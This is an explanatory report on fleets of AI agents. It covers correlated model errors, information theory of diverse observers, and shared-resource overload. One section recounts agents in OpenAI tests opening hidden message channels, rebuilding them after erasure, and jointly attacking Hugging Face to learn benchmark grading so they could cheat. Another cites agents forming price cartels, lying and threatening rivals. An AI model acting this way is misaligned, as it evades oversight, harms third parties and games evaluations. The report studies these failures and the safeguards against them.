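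Agents also had trouble with larger projects. When up to 80 agents built a computer game together, the older models proposed hundreds of conflicting changes that were never added to the program. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly avoided conflicts by working on separate files. Sonnet 5 was the only model that both shared files and completed most of its changes, but even its games were poor.

Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same choices, for the statistical reason already described. In one run, agents competing for a system with limited capacity submitted 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. In another experiment, three to eight agents sold the same product, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents still matched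 prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Blocking messages between agents may therefore not be enough to make them act independently.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task.

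METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which began on 11 July. Roughly 95% were copies of a single unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

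The numbers come with some uncertainty. METR had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. It relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model's analysis was misleading.

Most of the agents involved seem to have been stuck. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Some tasks had no solution. The agents mainly wanted to find out how the benchmark graded their answers so that they could cheat. They were wrong about the grading, and the attack did not improve their scores.

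In a large fleet, even rare behaviour is likely to occur somewhere. If each of 10,000 agents independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of opening an unauthorised channel, at least one would almost certainly open one, and the others would only have to find it to use it. In the incident, one agent opened the main channel with a request for help, and more than 50 agents were using it within a few hours.

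METR concluded that the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Some of the work depended on agents that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which an agent tested alone cannot do. But the agents never found the general method of cheating they were looking for, and METR could not determine how much of their coordination helped them and how much distracted them.

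#### Did the agents influence one another?

Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the channel for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in. Many had noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One continued partly because, it reasoned, its task was impossible and there were "peers doing it". Another paused over the harm it might do, then resumed when a different agent posted "GO". In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried.

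OpenAI quotes several agents that called the activity unethical and left, and others that objected to particular tactics. Their refusals had little effect on the attack, because an agent that leaves no longer restrains the agents that stay. The same was largely true in the consultancies that Shen and colleagues studied.

It is harder to show that the group made its members behave worse. METR used an automated classifier to identify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It listed information about the grading as a motive for 97 agents, an assignment from another agent for 25 and a wish to help other agents for 21. METR did not have time to check these results in detail. Anderson also points out that an agent was unlikely to find the channel unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The 90% figure therefore describes a selected group, and METR had no similar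 agents without the channel to compare it with.

The best counter-evidence is a study by Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), which Anderson summarises. They studied how misaligned ideas and behaviour spread from agent to agent, and found the risk easy to mitigate at present. Anderson cautions that ideas chosen by experimenters may spread less readily than those that emerge in a real fleet, so the result might partly reflect the difficulty of simulating such spread. The incident and the study are compatible if spread is easy to prevent but nobody had tried to prevent it.

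Training may have contributed too. OpenAI trains some models to delegate work to other agents and communicate with them, and it believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from this training. Its monitoring showed that severe forms of this communication became more common over one training run that contributed to the research model. That increase is consistent with OpenAI's explanation but doesn't rule out other causes. METR heard a similar suggestion from one researcher, but its investigation didn't cover the question.

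Another developer's agents have behaved similarly. According to Anderson, the UK AI Security Institute reported that copies of Mythos 5 had coordinated across separate test runs through public code repositories. He thinks Anthropic probably uses comparable training, and that confirming this would help show which kinds of training produce the behaviour.

#### Which safeguards were off?

The agents ran without the system prompts, automatic reviewers and safety classifiers that OpenAI uses in its public products. OpenAI switched off the classifiers that block hacking because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests.

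OpenAI later found that its production harness and system prompt could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The company produced both findings itself, with hindsight. If they are right, the incident is weak evidence about how a fully protected fleet would behave. But even a hundredfold reduction would not make a large fleet safe by itself. In the example of 10,000 agents, it would leave about a 10% chance that at least one opened a channel.

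Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, one team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board. In early July, heavy agent activity caused an outage, and the repair happened to erase the agents' messages. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board, and agents built another within days.

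OpenAI now requires monitoring of reasoning whenever models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing, and it is training agents to distrust unauthorised instructions. OpenAI says that monitoring each agent individually would have been enough in July. Individual monitoring will not always be enough, because it can miss harm that is spread across agents.

### Group tests in system cards

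A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and safety tests at release. As of 26 August 2026, Anderson had found only two forms of tests on groups. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 included some basic tests of what several agents can do together, and Vending-Bench Arena simulated agents running competing vending-machine businesses. His count does not include tests published with GPT-6 Astra, which was released that September, or with later models.

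In the Vending-Bench Arena simulation, some Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed this to a side effect of training for business tasks and for resistance to hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out of Opus 4.8. Testing a single agent could not have revealed the cartels or the threats to rivals, because both require competitors.

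Tests of a group's capability, such as those in the Opus 5 card, cannot replace tests of its conduct. In the experiments by Shen and colleagues, the Opus 4.1 organisations met the business goals better than single agents did, so a capability test would have shown an improvement.

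## What does a fleet gain when its agents perceive different things?

Perception diversity is the degree to which agents receive or extract different information about the same world. In the coin-under-a-cup example, a second observer added information only by looking separately. But a second look, database or model takes resources, so an operator needs to know how much the extra information is worth.

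Qian (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, gives a formula for what a fleet gains when its agents perceive different things. The paper is a single-author preprint and nobody has independently replicated its experiments, but the mathematics it builds on is older and more secure. J. L. Kelly showed in 1956 that the long-run growth of a gambler's money depends on how much information the gambler has, and Barron and Cover proved in 1988 that an investor's gain from an observation can't exceed the information it carries. Qian credits both results and applies them to fleets of AI agents.

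### What one observation is worth

Qian measures an agent's gain by how fast its budget, which could be money or computing time, grows when it reinvests everything it earns. Suppose that in each round an agent splits its whole budget between heads and tails, and gets back double whatever it placed on the correct side. Without information, it does best to split the budget equally, which leaves the budget unchanged.

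Now give the agent an observation that is right 80% of the time. If it places 80% of its budget on the side it observed, the budget grows to 1.6 times its size when the observation is right and shrinks to 0.4 times when it is wrong. In base-2 logarithms, the average growth is

0.8 × log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.4 = 0.28 bits per round,

so the budget doubles about every 3.6 rounds. The observation also carries 0.28 bits of information about the coin, because it cuts the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.72. The two numbers match for a general reason.

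Let the world be in state x with probability p(x). The agent places a fraction b(x) of its budget on each state, and each unit on the true state returns 1/r(x), where r(x) is the probability that the odds imply (one half for each side of the coin). When state x occurs, the budget changes by a factor of b(x)/r(x). These factors multiply from round to round, so their logarithms add, and over many rounds the growth per round approaches the average logarithm:

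G = Σ p(x) log [b(x)/r(x)] = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/r(x)] − Σ p(x) log [p(x)/b(x)].

The agent controls only the last sum, which is never negative and is zero only when b(x) = p(x). It therefore does best to split its budget in proportion to the probabilities. After an observation y, the same reasoning applies to the updated probabilities p(x|y), and the best average growth becomes Σ p(x,y) log [p(x|y)/r(x)]. Subtracting the best growth without the observation removes the odds:

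ΔG = Σ p(x,y) log [p(x|y)/p(x)] = I(X;Y).

The right-hand side is the mutual information between the world X and the observation Y. It is an upper limit because the budget grows more slowly under any other split. If the agent in the coin example placed 99% on the side it observed, its budget would shrink by 0.34 bits per round on average, even though its observation would be as good as before. *The Bayesian Origins of Growth Rates in Stochastic Environments* (2022) expresses growth as mutual information minus a penalty for wrong beliefs.

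The gain equals the mutual information only if each bet pays out in exactly one state. With other payoffs, the gain is at most the mutual information. The formula also assumes that the agent reinvests over many rounds. Qian excludes all-or-nothing goals, which would include finishing a job by a deadline.

### Pooling what a fleet perceives

Suppose the agents in a fleet pool their budgets and fuse their observations, meaning that they work out one set of probabilities from everything they have seen. Mathematically, the fleet is then a single agent with one long observation, and the same derivation gives

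ΔG of the fleet ≤ I(X; Y₁, …, Yₘ) ≤ H(X).

The middle term is the joint information, which is how much all m observations together reveal about the world. It can't exceed the world's entropy H(X), because observations can't remove more uncertainty than there is. A thousand agents that pool their observations of one coin gain at most 1 bit per round.

The first four versions of Qian's paper also claimed that when agents keep separate budgets, the sum of their growth rates cannot exceed the joint information. An outside reviewer found the error, which can be shown with two identical agents. Both see the coin perfectly and bet at fixed odds, so each doubles its budget every round, a growth rate of 1 bit. Their rates add up to 2 bits, but the coin has only 1 bit of entropy. This is possible because both agents can use the same fact, and at fixed odds neither reduces the other's winnings. A limit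 on the sum requires some link between their payoffs. For example, if the two agents bet only against each other, both back the winning side and get only their stakes back.

Qian corrected the claim in the fifth version, but the section on limits still says that a fleet's total growth stayed within the old ceiling. Data elsewhere in the paper show that the ceiling does not hold in general. In the first test, the separate growth rates of four models add up to 4.69 nats, in a task with an entropy of 1.92 nats.

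The correction matters when an operator is deciding whether duplicate agents are useful. Ten copies of an agent can use the same knowledge to serve ten different customers, but having all ten answer one question together adds no knowledge beyond what a single copy has.

### Three cases with one bit at stake

In each of these cases, X has two equally likely values, so there is exactly 1 bit to learn.

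| Case | First observer alone | Second observer alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second observer is a clone of the first, 80% accurate | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Second observer is independent, both 80% accurate | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits | 0.46 bits |
| X is the exclusive-or of the two signals | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

As with the coin under the cup, a clone that repeats the first report adds nothing.

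The two independent observers agree 68% of the time, and when they do, they are right 94% of the time. When they disagree, their reports cancel out and the full bit of uncertainty remains. On average, 0.54 bits of uncertainty remain, so the pair has gained 0.46 bits. The second observer adds 0.18 bits of that gain, and a third would add only 0.13 more, because each new report partly repeats the earlier ones.

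With this extra information, the pair knows better when to trust its best guess, but the guess is no more accurate. It is still right 80% of the time, since the pair can only pick at random when its members disagree. A fleet can use this by staking more when its observers agree, or by acting only when they agree and passing the other 32% of cases to a person. If the fleet has to answer every time with the same stake, the second observer doesn't help.

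In the exclusive-or case, X is 1 if the two signals differ and 0 if they match. Suppose a server and a client program are each equally likely to be running version 1 or version 2, and they fail to connect if the versions differ. One agent sees the server's version and the other sees the client's. Together they can tell for certain whether the connection will fail, but neither can predict it better than chance alone, so testing them separately would make both look useless.

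An operator who keeps only the agents with the best individual scores would therefore discard this pair. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proposes using mutual information instead to choose models one at a time. This avoids selecting clones, but choosing one model at a time would still miss an exclusive-or pair, because neither signal is useful without the other.

### Tests on language models

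In Qian's first test, four small models made 100 decisions, each with seven possible actions. The world X was the correct action, and the observation Y was the action the model chose. The entropy of the correct action was 1.921 nats, of which the best model alone captured 1.779. The best pair captured 1.869, a gain of 0.09 over the best model. Some pairs of weaker models gained about 0.2 over the better of the two. A second model could add less to the strongest one because only 0.14 nats remained to be captured. Both models in the best pair came from the same family, so models from the same developer can perceive the world somewhat differently.

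These gains are probably overestimates. Two models choosing among seven actions can produce 49 pairs of answers, so with only 100 decisions, even a second model that answered at random would seem to add information. Qian also reports confirming that a repeated run with identical answers adds no information and that joint information never exceeds the entropy of the world, but both results would hold whatever the data.

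A larger test used ten models from five families on three classification tasks. For every extra nat of information, a model's growth on decisions held back for testing rose by 0.935 nats. Qian calculated this growth from the models' answers, and the models did not manage a budget themselves. In all three tasks, pairs of models with different strengths had more joint information than redundant pairs.

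In a later experiment, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did bet against one another. Qian fixed the predictions and pass marks before the run. Across four arrangements of signals, the difference between two agents' growth rates matched the difference in their information to within 0.046 nats. Overlapping signals were worth less together than the sum of their separate values. When Qian made the outcome the exclusive-or of two signals, each was worthless alone, but together they yielded 0.62 nats out of a possible 0.69.

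In one check, clones with identical information should have ended with equal wealth, but they did not. The models' outputs vary randomly from run to run, and some agents bet everything, so a small difference in choices could lead to a permanent difference in wealth.

The experiment shows that a capable model can use complementary signals that someone has designed. In a real fleet, the amount of distinct information depends partly on how much the models' reasoning differs.

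### How alike are different models' errors?

Mixing models from several companies does little to reduce the overlap in their errors. The earlier figure of 60% agreement when two models are both wrong comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). On another leaderboard, where questions had more options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random errors. Other things equal, two models from the same company agreed on errors only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies. One model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong.

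Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same with a different measure. Accurate models agree often just because both are right, so their measure subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

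One study used a measure of similarity between models that is 0 when they err independently. Among 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy, though the study used multiple-choice questions and did not establish why. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy, which is a problem for fleets in which one agent reviews another's work.

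Newer models show the same overlap. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a mixed set of questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 across families. On a harder set, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38.

In the coin example, suppose two observers are each 80% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.46. Together they have 0.35 bits of information about the coin, compared with 0.46 bits if their errors were independent, and the second observer adds only 0.07 bits. They agree 83% of the time, more often than independent observers would, but they are right in only 86% of those cases instead of 94%. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) recommends treating unanimous agreement as a possible warning sign when the situation is new or ambiguous.

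Pairwise correlations can also understate how often all models fail at once. Chen gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed the same 17 (5.2%), so no method of choosing among their answers could have solved those problems. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 would fail on only about 2%. Seventeen is a small count, but pairwise correlations were similarly incomplete in the overload example.

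Other tasks give even higher correlations. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of 15 small models making rough numerical estimates had a correlation of about 0.65 on measures that limit the effect of outliers. Errors were not detectably more alike between models from the same family. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The human range comes from other questions. The 0.77 also reflects more than shared flaws, because forecasters share some error whenever an event surprises everyone.

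A company name is a poor guide to independence, so an operator would need to measure independence. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) proposes a test that needs no correct answers. It compresses two models' responses to open-ended prompts, separately and together. If compressing them together saves a lot of space, the models share patterns in how they write. On a scale of shared errors where 0 is chance, the most similar pairs among 38 models by this measure scored 0.167, and the most different pairs scored 0.086. Differences in the meaning of the responses did not predict shared errors in the same way. The association between writing patterns and shared errors is modest, and even the most different pairs erred together more than chance would predict.

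### What can an operator vary?

An operator can give agents different data, tools, models or instructions. Different data matters most, because agents that all read the same document can't learn more from it than it contains, even if they run on different models. In the two-server experiment, one agent with a live reading could have learned that server A was working again, but even 16 different models could not have learned this from the outdated report.

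A fleet can gain a great deal when its agents have different data. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested 15 models on 65 decisions in which each agent knew some facts the others lacked. With only its own facts, an agent chose correctly 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model. An agent with all the facts chose correctly 81% of the time on average. The researchers built the tasks so that the shared facts pointed to a wrong option, which made the separate facts decisive. The gain may be much smaller in ordinary work.

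Giving agents different data adds work and risk beyond the price of access. Someone has to keep each extra source current, and each source is another place where false information can enter. If agents see only part of the data, someone also has to combine the parts. Tools raise similar issues, since a tool adds diversity mainly when it lets an agent observe something the others can't, such as by running a program that the others only read.

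A different model can detect what another missed in the same document, or draw on different training. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared changing the model with changing the instructions. It used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and had the agents vote.

| Agents | Accuracy averaged over seven benchmarks |
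|---|---|
| 16 with the same model and instructions | 65.3% |
| 8 with the same model and different personas | 65.4% |
| 4 with a mix of models and the same instructions | 67.3% |
| 2 with different models and different personas | 67.7% |

A persona is an instruction such as "You are a careful logician". Two varied agents did better than 16 identical ones. However, the baseline is an average over the three models, so part of the gain may come from including a better model. The researchers note that the result may not extend to larger models.

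Giving agents different personas is the easiest way to vary them, but the different wording that results is weak evidence that they have different information. Yang and colleagues estimated how many distinct lines of reasoning the agents' outputs contained. On a set of science questions, personas raised this number from 1.20 to 1.35 but raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Mixing models raised the number less, to 1.25, but raised accuracy by 2.5 points.

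Operators who use several models have to test and maintain each one, and the fleet behaves less consistently. Some of the models may also be weaker. Chen found that a varied group did better than repeated answers from one model when the group's members were about equally good, but that combining models rarely beat the best single model.

### Why is fusing observations a separate problem?

A fleet reaches the ceiling on its gain only if someone combines every observation correctly. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the agents in each group together had all the facts they needed, but after discussion the groups chose correctly only 30% of the time. Most models did about as well in Anthropic's similar test, described earlier, but Mythos 5 did much better.

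The agents had difficulty getting the facts into the discussion. When Li and colleagues made every agent disclose everything at the start, accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 4% to 93% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 98% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a smaller test, just asking GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information raised their accuracy to 47%. Discussion helped larger groups less, adding 35 percentage points in groups of three and less than one point in groups of seven. People have the same weakness. *Consilience* (2026) cites a review of experiments in which human groups spent much more time on facts that everyone knew than on facts that only one member knew.

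A short procedure helped without requiring agents to share everything they knew. Over two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarised the evidence and voted. GPT-4.1 groups reached 80% with this procedure, and two Gemini models reached 73% and 74%.

Even when all the answers are visible, combining them can give a worse result than using the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. The best model scored 90.5%, but a majority vote scored 84.3%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, so that answer could win the vote even when other models were right.

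A fleet could instead choose one model for each question, but the chooser has to know which model to trust. Chen tried four such methods on the mixed set of questions, where a perfect chooser would have gained 4.4 percentage points over the best model. The most successful method captured 9% of that gain, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In one method, GPT-5-mini did the choosing and picked the same model every time.

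Ideally, an operator would calculate the probability of each state from the full combination of reports, including how the agents' errors depend on one another. With seven possible answers, four agents can produce 2,401 combinations, and ten agents can produce over 280 million. An operator will never observe most of them, so any practical method has to simplify. In Qian's first test, giving four models equal weight produced growth of 1.315 nats on the held-back decisions, less than the 1.423 of the best model alone, even though the four models' reports together contained more information.

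Sharing everything avoids some of these difficulties, but it adds reading time and leaves every agent with the same information. Shared information suits a fleet that makes one joint decision. If each agent then acts on its own, sharing can recreate the crowding seen in the two-server experiment.

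## When does diversity overload a shared resource?

Agents often decide independently whether to use a charging point, a radio channel or a server, and the resource has to meet their combined demand. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) tested how differences between agents affect that demand and concluded that diversity and learning make overload more likely when capacity is scarce but almost eliminate it when capacity is plentiful.

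He measures scarcity by the capacity-to-population ratio, C/N, which is the number of agents a resource can serve at once divided by the number that may want it. Seven electric cars that share two charging points have a ratio of 0.29.

### Seven small models and one resource

In each round of the experiment, seven agents chose whether to try for the resource or hold back. If the number that tried was at most the resource's capacity, C, those that tried scored +1 and the others −1. If more than C tried, the resource was overloaded and the scores were reversed. This is a version of the El Farol problem, named after a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't crowded. Johnson tested every value of C from 1 to 6.

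These agents were much simpler than a coding agent. Each used one of six small language models with 124 to 410 million parameters (one model appeared twice). The model read a list of how many agents had tried in recent rounds, such as "3,1,2,4,", and gave a probability for each possible next number. Ordinary code then added up the probabilities from 0 to C. The total, p_LLM, is the model's estimate of the chance that the next round won't overload. Finally, the code combined this with the agent's disposition p:

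p_eff = p × p_LLM + (1 − p)(1 − p_LLM),

and the agent tried with probability p_eff. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that there will be room. An agent with p = 1 follows the forecast and tries 80% of the time, while an agent with p = 0 opposes it and tries 20% of the time. At p = 0.5 the forecast has no effect. The agents never learned what C or N was.

Johnson compared five levels of sophistication.

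| Level | Models | Do agents adjust p? | Do agents form groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None in practice: independent coin flips with probability C/N | No | No |
| 2 | Identical | Yes | No |
| 3 | Different | No, p = 1 for all | No |
| 4 | Different | Yes | No |
| 5 | Different | Yes | Yes |

Johnson calculated the results for levels 1 and 2, and ran levels 3 to 5 for 500 rounds with each of 20 random seeds at every capacity. When C was below 4, level 1 overloaded least and level 2 most. From C = 4 upwards, levels 4 and 5 did best, and their overload was close to zero once C/N exceeded 0.6. The curves for all five levels crossed near C/N = 0.5, and in about the same place with 11 and 15 agents. He therefore advises a city with seven cars and two charging points to install identical cheap software, and a city with five charging points to invest in diverse models that learn.

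At level 5, a new rule let agents join others with a similar p. In a typical run at C = 2, they split within about 50 rounds into three followers, three opposers and one agent on its own. The groups did not match the models' developers, since one of Meta's two OPT models joined the opposers and the other stayed alone. Compared with level 4, groups made overload less frequent when capacity was scarce and more frequent when it was plentiful. With 15 agents, overload was 11.9 percentage points less frequent at C/N = 0.40 and 8.9 points more frequent at 0.67.

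The most striking result is at C = 1, where the level 5 system overloaded in 91.5% of rounds but the followers won 84.2% of the time. Holding back counts as a win in every overloaded round, and trying for the resource can win only in the other 8.5%, so the followers must have won at least three quarters of all rounds without getting the resource. Johnson presents this as individuals profiting while the collective fails, but if the agents were hospital monitors sharing a wireless channel, these winners would rarely have sent any data.

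### Where does the crossover come from?

Level 1 is easy to calculate. At C = 2, each of the seven agents tries with probability 2/7, and the chance that more than two try is

1 − (5/7)⁷ − 7(2/7)(5/7)⁶ − 21(2/7)²(5/7)⁵ = 0.32.

At C = 1, the same calculation gives 26%. But each coin in this baseline is already set to the right rate, C/N. The agents at levels 3 to 5 have no such setting, so comparing them with level 1 does not isolate the effect of diversity. Only the step from level 2 to level 4 changes the models and nothing else, and in that step diversity reduced overload when capacity was scarce.

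The decision rule also tends to keep demand near half the population. The seven dispositions start evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so their average is 0.5. If the models' forecasts agree, a forecast that makes a follower more likely to try makes an opposer less likely to try by the same amount, so expected demand is 3.5 regardless of capacity. Learning and disagreement between forecasts can shift this, but Johnson reports that at level 5 demand stayed around three or four even when there was room for more.

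The table shows how often seven agents would overload the resource under simple rules that don't involve a language model. In the last two rows, agents in the same group always make the same choice, and separate groups choose independently.

| Rule | C = 1 | C = 2 | C = 3 | C = 4 | C = 5 | C = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each tries with probability C/7 | 26% | 32% | 35% | 36% | 36% | 34% |
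| Independent, each tries half the time | 94% | 77% | 50% | 23% | 6% | 1% |
| Groups of 3, 3 and 1, each tries half the time | 75% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 13% |
| One group of 7, tries half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The curves for the two independent rules cross between C = 3 and C = 4, as the curves in the experiment do. The crossover therefore requires neither diversity nor learning. It appears whenever we compare agents that try half the time with agents whose rate matches capacity. Johnson calls the crossover arithmetical and cites a much older model of bar attendance, *Evolutionary freezing in a competitive population*, which used no language models.

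Johnson explains the effect of groups by the variance of demand. If groups choose independently and each tries with probability p, this variance is p(1 − p) times the sum of the squared group sizes. That sum is 19 for groups of three, three and one (3² + 3² + 1²), 25 for groups of three and four, and 49 if all seven move together. He argues that splitting the population into groups prevents the largest herds and so reduces overload under scarcity.

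Variance has this effect only when average demand is below capacity. When it is above, more variable demand means more rounds in which demand happens to fall low enough to fit. In the table, grouping lowers overload at C = 1 and C = 2 and raises it from C = 4, the same reversal that Johnson observed between levels 4 and 5. A simpler explanation is therefore that groups made demand more variable at every capacity. (Herding alone also can't explain why level 2 did worst, because a single herd overloads only as often as it tries.)

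Large groups can still do more damage when they overload a resource. At C = 2, the average number of agents over capacity, counting rounds without overload as zero, is 1.6 for independent agents that try half the time, 1.9 for groups of three, three and one, and 2.5 for one group of seven.

An operator could not reproduce level 1 by installing identical language models and telling them to try with probability C/N. In the participation task described earlier, Ezaki and colleagues also told newer models to participate randomly and independently with probability 1/3. With no identifier in the prompt, GPT-6 Sol participated in 3% of its answers and Gemini 3.8 Flash in none. When the prompt instead contained a private random number, these two models and GPT-6 Luna participated exactly when the number was below 1/3, in all 768 answers. The "cheap software" that did best under scarcity is a random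 number generator set to C/N, which operators can supply in ordinary code.

### Do larger models do better?

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) let commercial models make the choice directly. They ran 43 experiments of 30 to 100 rounds, each with three or four agents. The scoring was the same, but these agents knew N and C, saw recent attendance and were told to maximise their own total score.

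When four agents shared a resource with room for two, the larger models (GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models from the same three companies overloaded it in 53.8%, and agents deciding by independent coin flips would do so in 31.25%. Mori and Johnson conclude that more capable agents can make collective failure more likely.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The researchers acknowledge that the runs also differed in the personalities the prompts assigned and in how randomness was added. They report no confidence intervals, and all the models are now old. Because C/N was exactly 0.5, the comparison also doesn't show whether capability helps or hurts on either side of the crossover.

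Coin flips are also the wrong standard for agents told to maximise their own score. If the other three agents flip fair coins, an agent that tries wins only if at most one of them also tries, which happens half the time. An agent that holds back wins only if all three try, which happens one time in eight, so an agent scores better by trying more often. Trying and holding back become equally good when every agent tries about 65% of the time, and the resource then overloads in 57% of rounds. The smaller models were close to this figure, so their overload could come from the scoring rule rather than poor reasoning. The larger models overloaded the resource more often than the scoring rule would explain.

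However, some of the reported figures are hard to reconcile. An overload requires at least three of the four agents, so if 72.5% of rounds were overloaded, the average agent must have taken part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds. But 19 of the 20 agents in the four-agent runs with large models belong to a cluster of 42 agents that averaged 20.6%, which is too low even if the other 23 agents never took part in one. Unless the figures come from different runs, at least one must be wrong.

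### The effective number of independent agents

When agents' choices are positively correlated, total demand varies as much, relative to its average, as it would in a smaller fleet of independent agents. The size of that smaller fleet is the effective number of independent agents. It follows from the variance formula used earlier:

N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

For 100 agents with a correlation of 0.1, N_eff is about 9. Adding more agents can never raise it above 1/ρ, or 10.

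*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) applies the idea to agents that debate a question. On difficult multiple-choice questions, the answers from thirty copies of a small Qwen model varied about as much as those from 1.2 independent agents. Of the changes the researchers tested, only mixing model families raised the maximum variety. However, they measured answers, and a fleet whose agents give similar answers might still spread its requests well.

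Mori and Johnson use a different formula, based on the correlation ρᵢⱼ between each pair of agents' choices:

S_eff = N² / Σ ρᵢⱼ²,

where the sum includes each agent's correlation of 1 with itself. Squaring makes small correlations look harmless. For 100 agents with a correlation of 0.1, S_eff is 50, although the variance of demand corresponds to about nine independent agents. Squaring also removes the sign, so two agents that take turns perfectly score the same as two that always collide.

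S_eff did not distinguish good outcomes from bad ones in the experiments. In runs with three agents and a resource with room for one, every agent in a group had the same personality. Groups of cautious agents overloaded the resource in 25% of rounds, contrarians in 70%, trend-followers in 81% and optimists in 89%. S_eff was between 2.88 and 2.98, out of a maximum of 3, in all four groups.

The difference was how often the agents tried. Three fully independent agents that each try 80% of the time overload a single place in 90% of rounds, so the optimists' result doesn't require any correlation. An operator therefore needs to know the average request rate as well as the effective number. A higher effective number makes total demand steadier, which keeps it within the limit if average demand is below capacity but keeps the resource overloaded if average demand is above capacity.

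### Different behaviour and different information

These results are consistent with the gains from diversity in the previous section, which came from perception diversity. Agents there had different information about the world, and someone combined it. In Johnson's experiment, every agent read the same history of demand. The models may have made different forecasts from it, but each forecast fed into a separate coin flip and nobody fused them, so the ceiling on the value of fused information is not the relevant limit. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) points out that Hong and Page's theorem, which proves that a diverse group can outperform a group of individually better agents, assumes an effective way to combine members' contributions. A charging point only adds up requests.

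The experiment mainly varied behavioural diversity, since followers and opposers respond in opposite ways to the same forecast. In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) define the value of such diversity as the best reward a team can earn when its members may act differently, minus the best it can earn when all must act alike. They prove that this gain depends on the shape of the reward.

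Suppose there are M tasks, one agent is enough to complete any of them, and the reward is the share of tasks completed. If each agent can choose only one task, N identical agents all choose the same one and complete only that task, while N agents that divide the work complete min{M, N} tasks. Dividing the work therefore raises the reward by (min{M, N} − 1)/M, which is one half with two tasks and at least two agents. It gains nothing if a second agent on a task adds as much as it would elsewhere. The two-server study by Ezaki and colleagues fits this account, because spreading requests completed more jobs only where the other server would have been idle.

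With a single resource, agents can only try to use it or hold back. The best outcome at C = 2 is for two agents to try and five to hold back, so agents still need to behave differently. A rota would achieve this in every round. In Johnson's experiment, the resource was overloaded under scarcity because the mix of dispositions sent about half the agents to it regardless of its capacity.

Agents with identical decision rules can still act differently if they observe different things. For this reason, Amir and colleagues found that the advantage of giving agents different rules in simulated robot tasks disappeared as the agents' observations became richer. The private random numbers given to language models work the same way.

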